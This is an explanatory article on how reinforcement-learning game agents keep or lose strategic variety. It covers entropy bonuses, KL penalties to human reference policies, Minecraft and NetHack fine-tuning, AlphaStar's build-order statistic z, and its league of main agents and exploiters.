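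### Cycles at different levels of skill

How much variety a strong agent needs also depends on how many strategies at its level form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that there are few such cycles among the worst players, very many in the middle and few again near the top. A plot with skill on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling on the horizontal axis would resemble a spinning top.

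To measure this, they collected many strategies for a game, recorded how each did against every other, and computed the equilibrium of the resulting table. They grouped the strategies used in the equilibrium into a first cluster, removed them, and repeated the process on the rest until none were left. Earlier clusters represent greater skill, and the size of a cluster is a measure of how many strategies a player at that level has to mix. For tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and tiny-board versions of Go and other games, they built about 1,000 players per game from search programs of different depths, including some that tried to lose. The clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top.

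They also simulated training with a small group of strategies, repeatedly replacing the oldest with one that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled through strategies, but above a certain size, which varied by game, the group reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments. They argue that an agent that begins with imitation starts at a higher skill level, where it needs fewer different opponents.

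The StarCraft II evidence is less direct, since it comes from the 900 agents of AlphaStar's final league. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that it describes the agents AlphaStar's training produced, not necessarily the game. The early agents look very weak partly because later ones trained specifically to beat them.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion human chess games. The number of three-way cycles and the cluster sizes both peaked at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700. Most players are in that range and it supplies the most games, so some of the peak could come from the amount of data. *JiangJun* (2023) found the strongest cycling at middle ratings in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

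Chess, Xiangqi, Go and the other board games in these studies all have perfect information, so a single unbeatable strategy exists and strategies can be expected to narrow at the highest level of play. Czarnecki and colleagues did not find this narrowing in Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game. It resembled Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, in which stronger players have to mix more strategies. A strong chess program can probably lose most of its variety without much harm, but these results don't show that the same is true in poker or Stratego, and they support it only weakly in StarCraft II.

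## Entropy bonuses and penalties for leaving an earlier policy

Training penalized the two Stratego programs, DeepNash and Ataraxos, for moving away from a reference policy. Developers of other agents use similar bonuses and penalties, either to keep an agent trying different actions or to keep it close to human play. The most common are an entropy bonus and a KL penalty.

### The two objectives and their best policies

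Suppose an agent chooses among several actions, and action *a* earns an average reward r(a). For whole strategies, r(a) can be the win rate. With an entropy bonus of weight β, training maximizes

Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The second sum with its minus sign is the entropy, here with natural logarithms. With a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy p₀, training maximizes

Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / p₀(a))

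At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. A small increase in p(a) must therefore have the same effect for every action. For the KL objective that effect is r(a) − β ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = p₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The same steps without p₀ give the best policy under an entropy bonus:

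p(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Z

If the reference gives each of *n* actions the probability 1/n, the KL penalty equals β(ln n − H), where H is the policy's entropy. The objective with the KL penalty then differs from the one with the entropy bonus only by a constant, so both have the same best policy. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out that a uniform reference turns the KL objective into that of soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus.

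For the three StarCraft II plans with win rates of 52%, 50% and 48%, the formulas give these mixtures:

| | Early attack | Build-up | Air assault | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mixture | 60% | 30% | 10% | 51.0% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 66% | 27% | 7% | 51.2% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 93% | 6% | 0.3% | 51.9% |
| Entropy bonus, β = 0.1 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 50.3% |
| Entropy bonus, β = 0.01 | 87% | 12% | 1.6% | 51.7% |

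The KL penalty with β = 0.01 leads to exactly the mixture that training without a penalty reached at t = 100. In this simple setting, training with a KL penalty always ends at the mixture that ordinary training reaches at t = 1/β, so the penalty has the same effect as stopping ordinary training early. It slows the narrowing and eventually stops it, but with a small β the mixture is already very narrow by then.

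With β = 0.1, the entropy bonus leaves the agent weaker than the human mixture it started from, because the bonus favours using all plans equally often and the human players already preferred the better ones. A KL penalty cannot make the agent weaker than its reference policy if training finds the best policy for the penalised objective. The reference policy has zero penalty, so any policy that replaces it must gain at least as much reward as the penalty subtracts.

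Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a weight that works in one game says little about the right weight in another.

Many training programs use the KL divergence in the opposite direction, with a penalty of β Σ p₀(a) ln(p₀(a)/p(a)). This penalty is infinite if the agent drops an action that the reference uses, whereas the penalty in the first version is finite. With β = 0.01 the plans end up at about 87%, 11% and 2%, so the air assault keeps roughly seven times the share it has under the first version.

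### Dropping an action before learning its value

Suppose the air assault wins 48% of its games only because the agent controls flying units badly, and would win 60% with practice. The human mixture uses the air assault in 100 of every 1,000 games. Once that number falls to three, the agent gets little practice with the air assault and may never learn that it has given up what could be its best plan. Researchers call this premature convergence. An entropy bonus with β = 0.01 would keep about 16 air assaults per 1,000 games, and a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would keep about 73.

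Entropy bonuses are usually added to discourage early convergence to poor deterministic policies. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that the bonus improved exploration in this way, and credits the idea to Ronald Williams and Jing Peng, who proposed it in 1991. The paper introduced A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update one shared network. The bonus had a weight of 0.01 for Atari games and a car-racing simulator and 0.0001 for simulated robots. The paper's main scores compare whole algorithms, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the bonus.

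Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues tested the bonus more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018). In a grid of 25 squares, an agent started in one corner and could walk to a good reward in a second corner or a worse one in a third. The researchers calculated the exact gradient, so sampling noise did not affect the results. About 25% of the runs ended with the worse reward without the bonus, and none did with an entropy bonus that shrank during training.

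The runs that failed had reached a region where small changes to the policy barely affected the reward, and worse policies lay between them and the better solution. The theorem that exact policy gradients eventually reach the best action helps little here, because it allows unlimited updates. The entropy bonus made the region less flat, and as a result many small changes led to improvement.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated robots to move, setting the randomness of their actions directly. On two of the robots, Hopper and Walker, the more random policies ended with two to eight times the reward of the least random one. The best step size for both robots was also ten times larger at the highest randomness than at the lowest. On a third robot, HalfCheetah, final rewards were similar at all levels of randomness. Each result averages only five runs, and the researchers caution against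 drawing fine distinctions between results.

These rewards come from tests with the randomness switched off. Randomness helped find a better policy during training, but the tested policy always chose the same action in the same situation. An entropy bonus can therefore make an agent stronger without leaving any variety in the released version.

### Later tests of the bonus

Later experiments with PPO, a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, showed smaller benefits. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) compares entropy bonuses, minimum entropy levels and several kinds of KL penalty at large scale. None helped significantly, except on HalfCheetah, where the minimum entropy level helped most. This is nearly the reverse of Ahmed and colleagues' results. The paper suggests that PPO's limit on updates makes a KL penalty redundant, and that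 a well-chosen random starting policy explores enough without a bonus. Ahmed and colleagues used a much simpler algorithm without that limit, which may explain part of the difference.

*Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that standard PPO omits the entropy bonus on continuous control tasks because it brought no benefit. In the paper's tests, a larger bonus improved performance at some settings but hurt it when the weight was too large. Agents with higher entropy also tended to perform better, but the paper concludes that this was partly a side effect of better training, since an agent that has learned well reaches situations where acting randomly does little harm.

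Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* that conventional neural network regularization also often brought large improvements, especially on harder tasks. These techniques do not reward random actions, so a gain from an entropy bonus does not necessarily mean that the agent lacked variety.

These experiments all concern an agent's performance at a single task. They give good reason to treat the entropy bonus as a training aid whose value depends on the task and the algorithm, but little evidence that it preserves strategies in a competitive game.

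### Random actions instead of new plans

An entropy bonus usually rewards randomness in individual actions, so an agent can earn it by switching between orders that have the same effect, without learning a second plan.

The two ways of adding an entropy bonus affect an agent's choice of plan differently. A3C counts only the entropy of the current decision, while soft actor-critic also counts the entropy of later decisions as reward. According to *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022), soft actor-critic's method draws an agent towards situations where its policy acts randomly.

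The effect on plans can be large. Suppose the air assault involves five more decisions than the other plans, each between two orders that work equally well. There are then 2⁵ = 32 times as many ways to play it, and the soft actor-critic objective multiplies its share by 32 before the shares are scaled to add up to one. With β = 0.1, the agent would use the air assault in 92% of its games, although it is the weakest of the three plans. A smaller β gives differences in win rate more weight but does not remove the factor of 32.

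A KL penalty to a human reference avoids this problem. The reference's probabilities for the 32 variants add up to the plan's share of human play, so splitting the plan into variants leaves the optimum at 66%, 27% and 7%. This works only if the imitation stage learned how often people choose each plan.

In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building, random key presses and mouse movements almost never add up to a useful plan. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an attempt to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which takes a long sequence of steps, from chopping wood to mining iron and diamonds. The paper reports that an agent starting from random play, with an entropy bonus of 0.01, earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never reliably learned to collect logs, usually the first step.

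*Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proposes rewarding an agent for variety in the situations it reaches, which comes closer to rewarding new plans.

### Keeping skills learned from people

The Minecraft researchers got much better results by starting from human play. They trained a network to imitate the actions in about 70,000 hours of online videos, then trained it further on videos of early gameplay. During reinforcement learning, they replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty on KL divergence from the frozen pretrained policy. Until the agent learns which action is better, this penalty makes it act as a person might, whereas an entropy bonus would make it act at random.

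The resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of its games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal made them in 57% and 12% of their games. Without the KL penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 games, and the agent made only early items such as planks and crafting tables. It probably lost the skills for the later steps while it was still learning the first ones. Until it could reliably chop wood, it had no chance to use what it knew about pickaxes, and the updates for chopping wood changed the weights that held that knowledge.

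The researchers tried five step sizes for the version without the penalty and used the best, so the comparison doesn't depend on a step size that suited only the version with the penalty. They ran each version only once. They measured the number of items collected, so the results show that the penalty preserved useful skills but not that the final agent still played like a person.

A high penalty weight kept the agent from learning to earn the reward, and a low one didn't protect its skills. The researchers therefore started with a weight of 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training, which halves it about every 1,400 rounds. They wanted the agent to eventually maximize the reward, even if that took it far from the pretrained policy. Such a schedule protects human skills long enough for the agent to use them, but it doesn't permanently protect a human style. In the three-plan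 example, shrinking β towards zero raises the share of early attacks from 66% to 93% and then to nearly 100%.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of forgetting in NetHack, a game of exploring randomly generated dungeons. The pretrained policy was trained to imitate a strong rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the policy worse, and it did not recover. Training with a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy raised the score to more than 10,000.

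The penalty's effect also depends on the situations in which training applies it. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues applied it in the situations the agent was currently encountering. The same method failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms full of traps, and in a sequence of four tasks for a robot arm. In those experiments, the pretrained policy could handle only the later parts of the task. Its actions in the earlier parts were arbitrary, and the penalty pushed the agent to copy them. When the researchers applied the penalty only in situations stored from pretraining, the robot completed all four tasks 80% of the time.

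### When the reference is too certain

A reference trained on human examples can also be wrong and very confident about it. Rudner and colleagues studied this in robot control, where an action is a set of numbers such as joint movements. The reference policy predicts a mean action μ₀ and a variance σ₀², which should be large when it is unsure. The update for the agent includes the term

β (a − μ₀) / σ₀²

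which grows without limit as the variance shrinks. For an action 0.1 away from the predicted one, the fraction is 10 at a variance of 0.01 and 100 at a variance of 0.001.

A neural network trained to imitate a few demonstrations tends to predict a very small variance in situations far from any demonstration, where its predictions are least reliable. The penalty then pulls the agent strongly towards a poor prediction. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the reference policy's predicted actions the same and changed only the variance, from 0.01 to 0.001. At smaller variances, the penalty and the updates grew very large, and training became unstable or stopped improving. Values below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

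A Gaussian process solved the problem because this statistical model's uncertainty grows with distance from its examples. Setting a minimum variance did not solve it, nor did averaging several networks. In a task that required a simulated hand to open a door, the team gave every reference policy the same predicted actions and varied only the method of estimating uncertainty. Agents using the neural networks' estimates succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse, while the agent using the Gaussian process succeeded almost every time. The Gaussian process takes longer to compute, and with 15,000 examples on another task, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

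These experiments used only 15 to 25 demonstrations per task, far fewer than the human games available for StarCraft II or Go. But a similar problem can arise when an agent chooses among separate moves. Suppose a fourth plan wins every game, but the imitation stage gave it a probability of one in a million. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty uses that plan in only about one game in 7,500. With β = 0.01, it almost always uses the plan. The penalty that preserves human habits can therefore keep an agent from adopting a far better strategy that people rarely play.

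### A reference that moves with the agent

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, ran into this conflict with a StarCraft II program they built at Tencent with much less computing power than AlphaStar had. Their supervised policy lost some games to Platinum-league players, while AlphaStar's had reached the higher Diamond league. They argued that holding the main agent close to this weak policy would keep it from improving efficiently, so they added a KL penalty for diverging from the agent's own version from about 12 hours earlier. They applied this penalty only in the first four minutes of each game.

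The agents trained for 57 days, with the new penalty switched on for the last 15, and they improved much faster once it was on. Other changes late in the run may have contributed. One-week experiments with and without the penalty provide better evidence, and the version with it was clearly stronger.

As with the natural policy gradient, a moving reference doesn't limit the total drift. If the three-plan agent trains with β = 0.1 and replaces its reference each time it reaches the best mixture, its mixture after ten rounds is 93%, 6% and 0.3%, the same as with a fixed reference and β = 0.01. DeepNash also replaced its reference repeatedly, but its opponent learned alongside it, so one-sided play gave it no advantage. Against opponents who don't adapt, the agent keeps drifting until it uses only one plan.

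Han and colleagues also saw that a fixed reference and an entropy bonus may not be enough. They first tried a smaller copy of AlphaStar's training, which included an entropy bonus and a KL penalty for leaving the supervised policy. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a rush with small, fast Zerglings or a push with the sturdier Roaches. They suspected that the agents had explored too little. They later obtained more varied opponents by training separate copies of the supervised policy on human games that featured particular units or strategies.

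## Human build orders in AlphaStar's training

DeepMind trained AlphaStar with an entropy bonus, a KL penalty, and a method that acts directly on the agent's plan for the whole game. The team picked recorded human games at random, gave the agent a summary of what the human had built, and rewarded it for building the same things.

### Learning from 971,000 games

Vinyals and colleagues started with 971,000 replays (recordings of complete games) by players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22%. They trained one network for each race. At each step of a replay, the network receives what the player could observe and gives probabilities for what to do next, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking again. Training reduces the KL divergence between these probabilities and the human's actual choice. Since the human made only one choice, the divergence is −ln p, where p is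 the probability the network gave to that choice. It is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 2.3 when p is 10%.

The team then continued training on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" AI from 87% to 96% in Protoss mirror matches. On the ladder, the resulting agents reached 3,947 MMR as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg, close to the weakest players in the replays. They had learned to imitate strong players' choices but were still weaker, probably because small errors led them into situations that rarely come up in strong players' games. At this stage, Vinyals and colleagues cared more about getting a varied policy than a strong one, and they could also use that policy later to keep the agent exploring.

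Training on actions in the exact proportions found in human play can even be a disadvantage. Han and colleagues found that their Zerg agent played better when they trained it on fewer examples of waiting and of the general-purpose "smart" command, and on up to ten times as many examples of rare actions. Its win rate against the elite opponent rose from 68% to 85%.

### The statistic z

AlphaStar's team summarized each replay in a statistic called z. One part of z lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and the other records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. The network receives z as an input along with its observations, so during imitation it learns what people do when they follow that plan.

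Suppose again that human players choose the early attack in 60% of games, the build-up in 30% and the air assault in 10%. Without z, the network's best prediction at the start of a game is 60/30/10. If z lists a building that produces aircraft, the network can predict the air assault with near certainty. The prediction then has low entropy in any single game, and the variety comes from drawing a different z for each game. An agent that followed every z would play the three plans in human proportions, regardless of their win rates.

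During imitation, the team set z to zero 10% of the time. The network then had to predict the human's action from the game alone, so it also learned to play without a prescribed plan.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they needed knowledge of StarCraft to choose what to put into z, which describes openings and unit types and leaves most of the fighting to the agent. The Tencent team's version also recorded where on the map the player placed each of the first 20 items.

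### Rewards for copying a build order

Reinforcement learning starts from the supervised network's weights. The agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Throughout training, a KL term also penalizes the agent for moving away from the supervised policy, which stays fixed.

The main agents, which are meant to beat every opponent, also received pseudo-rewards for following a z drawn from the human games. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) describes the procedure based on a small reproduction of AlphaStar. Before each game, the training program picks a human replay with the same race and map. During the game, it compares what the agent has built with what the human had built by that point and turns the difference into a negative reward.

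The difference between two build orders is their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into the other. The table shows a made-up Protoss example that leaves out workers and has six items instead of 20.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Positions that differ | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human game | Pylon | Gateway | Assimilator | Nexus | Cybernetics Core | Pylon | | |
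| Agent, game A | Pylon | Pylon | Gateway | Assimilator | Nexus | Cybernetics Core | 5 | 2 |
| Agent, game B | Pylon | Forge | Pylon | Photon Cannon | Photon Cannon | Photon Cannon | 5 | 5 |

In game A, the agent builds its second Pylon early and otherwise follows the human plan. Inserting a Pylon after the first one and deleting the last one turns the human list into the agent's. One edit would not be enough, because the lists have the same length and differ in more than one position. In game B, the agent builds cannons for an early attack, and matching its list takes at least five edits, all replacements. Aligning the second Pylons would save one replacement but raise the total to seven edits. Comparing the lists position by position gives five differences in both games, so it cannot distinguish a slightly changed order from a completely different plan.

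For the rest of z, the training program uses the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. If the human game contained Zealots, Stalkers and Oracles and the agent's game contained Zealots, Stalkers and Immortals, the distance is two, one for the missing Oracles and one for the extra Immortals. If the entries record only whether something appeared, one Oracle counts the same as ten. Han and colleagues instead used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the differences.

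Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time, which affects how large it has to be. With wins worth +1 and losses −1, an air assault that wins 48% of its games has an average reward 0.08 lower than an early attack that wins 52%. An agent given an air-assault z will therefore switch to the early attack unless ignoring z reduces its reward by more than 0.08 per game on average. If the agent cannot tell when the pseudo-reward is active, the reduction has to exceed 0.32 in the games where it is. The KL penalty also discourages switching, so the pseudo-reward does not have to prevent it alone.

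In self-play, the opponent can also draw a human z for an unusual attack, which gives the agent practice defending against it. Vinyals and colleagues give this as a second reason for using human data, besides exploration, because they wanted agents that could cope with the strategies people are likely to use.

### What each use of human data added

The team tested these components one after another in a smaller experiment that used one map, only Protoss against Protoss games, only main agents as learners and 10¹⁰ training steps. It measured each agent's strength as an Elo rating from 11,000 games, with the rating of a program that never acts set to zero.

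| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest of the game's built-in opponents in the table. Starting from the imitation network made the agent much stronger, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points over imitation alone. The KL penalty added another 380, in line with the Minecraft and NetHack results. Rewarding the agent for following z added 140 points.

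These numbers measure strength, not variety. The experiment added the parts in only one order, so the numbers don't show, for example, what z would contribute without the KL penalty. The choice of opponents may also favour agents trained on human data. The ratings come from games against 40 early agents from the main training run and 17 "validation" agents, each trained with a fixed z that the team picked by hand, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. An agent that had practised against human build orders was better prepared for these strategies.

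The short training time matters most for the agent without human data. The full run processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent over 44 days. At that speed, 10¹⁰ steps take a little over two days. The rating of 149 shows that learning from scratch worked very poorly with 10¹⁰ steps, but it is weaker evidence about how well the method would work with twenty times as many.

### Signs of narrowing

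DeepMind warned in its October 2019 post that ordinary reinforcement learning would converge prematurely in StarCraft II, concentrating on the strategies that are easiest to improve and abandoning others that need more practice.

One of the paper's side experiments fits this account. AlphaStar could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, to keep its speed comparable to a human's. Its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411 when the team doubled this limit and to 1,392 when they removed it, although a faster player should have an advantage. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have focused more on controlling units in battle than on learning diverse strategies, but they did not measure how varied the faster agents' play was.

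The paper's most direct comparison of variety before and after reinforcement learning is a figure showing the units that the supervised and final Protoss agents built over multiple self-play games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the supervised agent can build every unit, and they make no such claim for the final one. I would treat this as a sign of narrowing, but not as a measurement of how many strategies the agent lost. Some units are poor choices in a mirror match, and a stronger player should build fewer of them. In self-play, each side's choice of units also depends on the other side's, so if one plan becomes common, the best replies to it do too. The figure also covers only one of the three races.

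### Playing without a prescribed plan

In its rated games against people, AlphaStar used the unconditional policy, with no z to follow. Setting z to zero in 10% of imitation training had prepared the network for this. Human build orders therefore shaped what the agent learned but did not dictate its openings on the ladder.

Without z, an agent can use a much narrower range of strategies than it is able to play. A randomly drawn z sets the plan the agent should try. When z is absent, the agent picks the plan itself, and training has pushed that choice towards whatever wins most, with only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus limiting the push. The same network might play a competent air assault when given the right z but almost never choose one on its own. Someone who watched only the ladder games could not tell whether the agent had lost a strategy or preferred another.

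The team could have drawn a new human z for every ladder game, which would have made the openings more varied. It is hard to say whether this would have lowered AlphaStar's rating. Han and colleagues' supervised agent beat the elite opponent 90% of the time both with z set to zero and with z drawn from 174 human games, but that opponent is far weaker than the people AlphaStar faced, and they tested the agent before reinforcement learning.

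### Does human data hold the agent back?

Liu criticizes AlphaStar for using human games in its imitation stage, its rewards for following z and its KL penalty. In his view, the z rewards push the agent to imitate people instead of looking for new tactics, and the KL penalty makes training more stable but prevents exploration. He adds that the program contains hand-coded knowledge of which units can perform which actions. He contrasts AlphaStar with AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed AlphaGo without any human games.

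Vinyals and colleagues argue that exploration without human data fails in StarCraft II. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, compared with at most 361 points in Go, and makes thousands of choices per game. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units gets worse results when it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. Random variation is extremely unlikely to produce the long, precise sequence of orders needed for aircraft to improve its results.

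The ablation supports this argument as far as strength is concerned, but it doesn't refute Liu. Human data can be necessary to reach a high level and still keep the agent away from good strategies that people rarely use. The KL penalty steers the agent away from plans to which the supervised policy assigns very low probability. However, each pseudo-reward was switched off three quarters of the time, and the agent also trained without z, so it had some room to depart from human build orders. At least one professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, found its strategies and style "entirely its own".

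Liu also criticizes AlphaStar's strategies as monotonous, which is a separate problem. He attributes it to training the agent to find a best response to a mixture of opponents, not to the human data. A penalty for departing from varied human play should make an agent's play more varied. Removing the penalty might have made AlphaStar's strategies more original, but probably less varied.

The Tencent project also suggests that less human knowledge would not have been enough, at least with limited computing power. Han and colleagues ran a small copy of AlphaStar's training that processed data at about a thirtieth of the original's speed. It narrowed to two early attacks even though it included imitation, z and a KL penalty. They then added more human knowledge by writing down what an expert would do in a few critical situations and penalizing the agent for deviating from it. An agent needs an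 enormous number of games to learn by trial and error what human players can read in the game's instructions, such as that Hydralisks are good against Mutalisks and that producing them requires certain buildings. Han and colleagues wanted the agent to explore long-term strategies instead of rediscovering these facts.

A more direct test of Liu's claim would train with the KL penalty at first and then phase it out, as the Minecraft researchers did. AlphaStar's ablation only adds human data step by step and never phases out the penalty, which leaves unclear whether the penalty still helped late in training or had begun to limit the agent.

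## AlphaStar's league of opponents

Human build orders gave AlphaStar's agents a range of plans to practise, but a plan's success also depends on the opponent. An agent that trains only against copies of itself faces only its own strategies, so an opening with an obvious counter can keep winning for a long time. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained the agents they wanted to release alongside other agents that trained to beat them, and called the whole group a league.

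The league started with 12 learning agents, four for each race, all copies of the supervised networks. During training, the program regularly added frozen copies of these agents to the league as permanent opponents. After 44 days, the league had almost 900 players.

### Main agents and exploiters

The agents that played on the ladder were main agents. The others were exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses and did not themselves have to be hard to beat. In an announcement quoted in PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*, DeepMind describes the exploiters as agents that "take one for the team".

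| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and past players | Main agents only | All past players |
| New copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps (about 11 hours) | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps (about 22 hours) | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
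| Reset to the supervised policy | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with a 25% chance |

A main agent plays 35% of its games in ordinary self-play against the current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against past main exploiters and older main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are no opponents of this last kind, it plays those games in self-play too.

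A main exploiter normally plays the current main agents. If it wins fewer than 20% of these games, it spends half its time playing their older, weaker copies, because an agent that loses nearly every game learns little. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Main exploiters do not train to beat league exploiters, so a league exploiter can succeed with a strategy that would be easy to counter.

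The resets add variety because an exploiter that starts again from human-like play may find a new trick instead of refining one that already works. Exploiters also trained without the human build orders in z. Vinyals and colleagues report that exploiters, unlike the main agents, quickly tried different combinations of units. Much of the league's variety was therefore in agents that DeepMind never intended to release.

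### Choosing opponents

Training against all past players equally often, as in fictitious self-play, avoids going round in circles but wastes many games on players that the agent almost always beats. AlphaStar's prioritized version chooses a past player B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where x_B is the agent's win rate against B, the sum covers all the candidates, and f is a weighting function. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents. A larger exponent p concentrates the games more strongly on them. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. Main exploiters use it, and so do main agents that are struggling.

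With three candidates and p = 2 as an example, the shares are:

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The default weighting pushes the agent to improve its worst matchups, so rare but effective counter-strategies matter. Suppose a league has 99 players that the agent beats 90% of the time and one exploiter that it beats 10% of the time. If the agent plays every opponent equally often, it meets the exploiter in 1% of its games. Raising its win rate against the exploiter to 60% then adds only half a point to its average, and the average would fall if the same change lost one point against everyone else. With the weight (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the exploiter appears in 45% of the games, and the same change adds about 22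 points.

### Testing the league's parts

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league in the same small setting they had used to test the human data. They first compared ways of choosing opponents in a league of only main agents. To measure forgetting, they took an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions and averaged it over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
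|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritized past players | 1,540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Prioritized past players only | 1,273 | 70% |
| All past players equally often | 1,143 | 69% |

Self-play alone produced an agent almost as strong as one trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past players, but the self-play agent lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Training only against past players prevented this but made the agent much weaker. The mixture avoided both problems, though Elo ratings alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer it to self-play.

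They then added exploiters to the mixture:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole leagues. Each league picks its players with Nash equilibrium probabilities, and its score is the share of games it wins. A league whose players cover each other's weaknesses can score well even if each player is easy to exploit, so the score is a poor measure of the single agent that DeepMind put on the ladder.

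The Elo gains are direct evidence that exploiters make main agents stronger. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from the main training run, and agents that had trained with league exploiters were better prepared for such opponents.

### Cycles among exploiters

Cycles of strategies that beat each other were common in the league, but almost all of them involved exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 included at least one exploiter, and about 200 consisted only of main agents.

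Part of the gap exists because the league had more exploiters than main agents. At one copy every 2 billion steps, the three main agents would have produced about 285 of the roughly 900 players. On that estimate, about one in 40 groups with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with one in 19,000 groups of main agents.

Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The equilibrium mixture of the whole league also gave most of its weight to recent players. One player entered the mixture on day 20, and newer agents had completely displaced it five days later. This evidence supports Vinyals and colleagues' conclusion that training did not cycle. It does not show that the main agents used varied strategies, because an agent that played one plan better every day would also beat all its older copies.

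### When a smaller league collapsed

The Tencent team's small copy of this league had one main agent and two exploiters of each kind. The exploiters didn't prevent the league from narrowing to two early attacks, and the whole league produced only a few types of units.

Han and colleagues attribute the exploiters' weakness to a lack of computing power. An exploiter that resets to the supervised policy has to catch up with a main agent that never resets. AlphaStar had enough computing power for its exploiters to do this within one training period. On Tencent's hardware, a period with as many steps would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up, and they fell further behind as the main agent improved.

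To give exploiters a better start, the team trained six copies of the supervised policy further, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks, burrowing Lurkers or an attack with workers. Six exploiters each started from one of these models, and two others from the ordinary supervised policy.

They also changed the exploiters' resets. At the end of a period, an exploiter continued from an earlier exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent. If several qualified, it took the one with the win rate closest to 50%. It returned to its starting model only if none qualified. The main agent therefore kept meeting opponents that were slightly weaker than itself but could still beat it.

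In a one-week comparison, exploiters trained this way used far more kinds of units, buildings and upgrades than exploiters in the plain copy. The main agent also became clearly stronger, but the league as a whole improved only slightly. Han and colleagues note that each new exploiter had half as much hardware as an exploiter in the plain copy.

The program TStarBot-X trained for 57 days, and its training also included the hand-written rules and the penalty for departing from a recent version. It then won 24–0 against two players from the Master league, just below Grandmaster, and 11–1 against two Grandmasters. All the games were Zerg mirror matches on one map, and both Master players specialized in other races.

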